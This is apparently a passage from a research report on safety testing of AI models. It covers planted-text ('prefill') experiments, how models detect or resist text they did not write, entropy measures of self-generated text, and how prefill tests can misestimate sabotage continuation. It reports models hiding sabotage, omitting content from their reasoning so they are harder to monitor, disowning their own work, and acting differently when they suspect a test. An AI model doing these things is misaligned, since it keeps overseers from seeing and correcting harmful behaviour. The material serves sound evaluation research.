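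Reading an agent's reasoning may also become a less reliable way to catch such cases. Mythos 5.1 followed instructions about what to leave out of its reasoning better than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 will be harder to monitor. Mythos Preview was also the model that most often hid its sabotage in the institute's test.

### Detecting planted text and resisting it

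Continuation tests are meant to show whether a model will abandon a course it has already taken. But if the model can tell that someone else wrote the record, it can reject it without changing its mind. Wang and colleagues, who planted arguments for big-budget games in text imitating Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning, call the ability to recognize such text "prefill awareness." They distinguish between detecting planted text and resisting it. A model detects the text if it says, when asked, that someone else wrote it, and resists if it moves away from where the text was heading.

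The researchers started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as tea or coffee, and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to seven different wordings. They then planted an argument for the opposite answer in one of three places: the reasoning, the first 25 or so words of the answer, or a complete earlier turn. When the argument was in an earlier turn, the user then asked for one final answer. Another model judged whether the tested model had moved away from the planted position. In a separate question, the tested model had to say, without reasoning first, whether the planted text was its own.

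Opus 4.5 often did one without the other:

| Where the planted text was | Resisted but didn't detect | Detected but didn't resist |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 25% | 11% |
| Start of the answer | 12% | 28% |
| Complete earlier turn | 28% | 4% |

Across all eight models and all places and types of planted text, the correlation between detecting the text and resisting it was only 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A model may therefore reject planted text without recognising it as foreign, or follow it despite recognising it.

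To find out what makes models resist, Wang and colleagues also planted text that argued for the option a model already preferred. In every model, the odds of moving away from the planted position were 6.5 to 32.4 times higher when the text opposed the model's preference. For example, a model that moved away from text it agreed with 5% of the time would move away from text it disagreed with about 25% to 63% of the time. Opposing text also made detection more likely in three of the four models that could detect planted text better than chance, but this effect was much smaller.

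These results suggest that resistance comes mainly from a model's preferences. That is somewhat reassuring for safety tests, because a model that drops a planted harmful plan may well be objecting to the harm. But recognizing that the text was planted could still contribute. When the researchers warned models that their text might contain planted passages, the models detected and resisted more of them. They also became more likely to disown text they had written themselves.

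### Why 88% is hard to interpret

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models recognise planted text in records of serious misconduct. The tested model continued records in which an assistant had already taken harmful actions. When asked afterwards whether it had written the earlier messages, Opus 4.5 correctly answered no in 88% of cases. Developers who treat every rejection of such a record as self-correction could therefore overestimate how well a model is aligned.

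The test has no control, because the researchers couldn't easily get Opus 4.5 to write such records itself. A model that disowned all misconduct, including its own, could score just as well, so we can't tell how much of the 88% comes from recognizing that the records aren't its own and how much from assuming that a well-behaved assistant wouldn't do such things.

Other experiments show that this can happen. Wang and colleagues gave models records of software repairs, some of which the models had written themselves. Several models were more likely to claim successful repairs as their own than failed ones. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the records, including most of its own successful work. A tester who used only repair records that Opus 4.6 had not written would have concluded that it was excellent at recognising foreign text.

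The testing software can also reveal to a model that it didn't write the text. In one set of records, the software added hidden tags to messages from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a reason to think the text wasn't its own. Removing the tags substantially changed how often models disowned the messages. A realistic test therefore has to reproduce the formatting as well as the content.

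In a more controlled test, the researchers took conversations from public collections and replaced some of the assistant's turns. Given one original turn and one replacement, Opus 4.6 would rate the replacement as more suspicious about 80% of the time. Opus 4.6 hadn't written the original turns either, so the test measures whether a model can spot a turn that doesn't belong rather than whether it recognises its own writing.

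Models rarely mention such suspicions unprompted. When the researchers only asked the models to continue, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only ones that ever pointed out a replaced turn, and they almost never did. This may help explain why Kirk and colleagues found low prefill awareness in all four models they tested, though they also used different models and sabotage records. A model that doesn't mention planted text may still suspect that it didn't write it.

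### A model is more certain after its own words

A model can react differently to its own text without saying anything about it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models are about the next token, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. A model that gives one token a probability of 99.7% and another the remaining 0.3% has an entropy of about 0.02 nats. A model that gives six tokens equal probability has an entropy of about 1.8 nats. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's median entropy was close to these values, at 0.02 on its own chat answers and 1.74 on ordinary web pages.

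G. and Lindsey report that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text overall. Chat answers may be easier to predict than web pages whoever writes them, so the researchers also had five models answer the same 20 questions and then predict the text of one another's answers. Every model was more certain when predicting its own answers than those of any other model. In this comparison, entropy on a model's own answers was barely lower for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower for those with about 70 billion.

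The base version of Llama did not show this advantage, so the training that turns a base model into an assistant seems to create it. In OLMo 3, the advantage appeared after instruction tuning, but only for text in the assistant's turn. After preference training, it also appeared for text elsewhere.

Part of the explanation is that a model keeps track of how surprising each new token is. To measure this, the researchers added different tokens to the same text and recorded how the entropy changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

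$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

$S$ is the surprisal of the added token. When a model picks tokens according to its own probabilities, their average surprisal equals $H$, so the first term is positive for tokens with above-average surprisal. These tokens make the model less certain about what comes next. The constant $\beta$ was close to zero for ordinary text but strongly negative at the start of a chat answer, where even a token of average surprisal made the model more certain. Changing the internal states that represent surprise also changed the entropy, which shows that these states help cause the effect.

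If this also holds for harmful answers, a model would be more certain how to continue a harmful beginning it had written than one someone else had planted, leaving less probability for alternatives such as refusing. But the researchers didn't test harmful text, and the greater uncertainty after planted text might only spread probability over different ways of continuing the harm.

### A plan that exists before the first word

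Assistants also seem to settle on a topic before they start writing. G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. For every request, the assistant chose from a much narrower range of topics than the base model did.

They then planted an opening on a particular topic, such as "Haggis is". They took it from the model's own answer to a request to describe haggis, so the style was its own. Over the next few hundred tokens, the model was less certain when this opening followed the open request than when it followed the request about haggis. The base model showed the reverse. Text can therefore be foreign to a model because it conflicts with the model's plan, even if the model could easily have written it in another context.

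The plan also affects whether the model says that someone planted the opening. The researchers had Llama answer a question and then report whether the answer's opening was planted. Before the report, they replaced the stored keys and values of the user's question with those from the matching request, so that the "food" question looked internally like a question about haggis. They left the answer's words and their stored states unchanged. In the five topics where Llama had reliably detected the planted opening, its probability of reporting one fell from 56–99% to less than 1% in four topics and 16% in the other.

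The model therefore seems to compare its answer with a plan stored in the states of the user's question, and only when it has to give a verdict. Changing the states that represent surprise had no effect on the verdict. Llama's uncertainty after foreign text and its ability to report that text must depend on different mechanisms, which fits the weak link between resistance and detection that Wang and colleagues found in other models.

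A harmful request might create a similar plan to refuse, which would conflict with a planted "Sure, here is". G. and Lindsey suggest that a defence could use the internal signs of planted text. But most of their detailed experiments involved one older model and simple requests. An agent's own words alternate with files, web pages and program output, and nobody knows how well these effects persist under those conditions.

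### What a planted beginning can show

Tests with planted text may overstate how well models turn back, because a model may abandon text more easily when it didn't write it. The clearest evidence comes from the reset-token experiments, where a partly trained Llama model usually reset after a planted unsafe beginning but rarely reset during an unsafe answer it had written itself.

We should also expect a difference even if a model can't recognise planted text, because the situations in which a model starts something harmful are not a random sample. Suppose that an agent starts sabotaging its task in one situation out of a thousand, and that it then carries on 90% of the time. In all other situations it never starts, and it continues planted sabotage only 3% of the time. A test that plants sabotage in randomly chosen situations will find a continuation rate of about 3.1%. That average is accurate,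 but it reveals almost nothing about the situations in which the agent would cause harm, where the rate is 90%.

The tests can also understate how well models turn back. A planted beginning may put a model in a state it would never reach on its own, so failing there doesn't necessarily mean it would fail after its own lapse. An agent's real lapse would usually follow a lot of legitimate work, and von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models recover well when their own correct steps are still in place. The reasoning model QwQ also recovered far more often from errors in its own text than from errors in another model's.

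How much this matters depends on where the harmful beginning would come from in practice. If an attacker plants it, or one model takes over from another, the model continuing the work did not write the beginning, and the test closely matches the danger. The institute's 7% is therefore fairly direct evidence about inherited sabotage, apart from the problem of models suspecting that they are being tested. It is much weaker evidence about whether Mythos Preview would abandon sabotage it had started itself.

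There is no good evidence on how often models start sabotage on their own, or how often they then stop. The institute saw no sabotage in its unprompted tests, but even 297 independent runs with no cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. Real work may also include situations that the scenarios don't cover.

Newer models' suspicion that they are being tested is harder to ignore. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the next version of its most capable model, on November 9, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In 43% of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal states suggested that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures from the model's system card and objects that Anthropic gives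 little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. Anthropic had described the effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour as modest so far.

Testers can reduce some of these problems. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring detection and resistance separately and making planted text more realistic. In their experiments, planted text was harder to detect when a model wrote it by imitating examples of the tested model's own answers. Anthropic starts some of its audits from real sessions in which a model behaved recklessly. These beginnings are authentic only for the model that wrote them, and Anthropic notes that they are unlike what a newer model would write.
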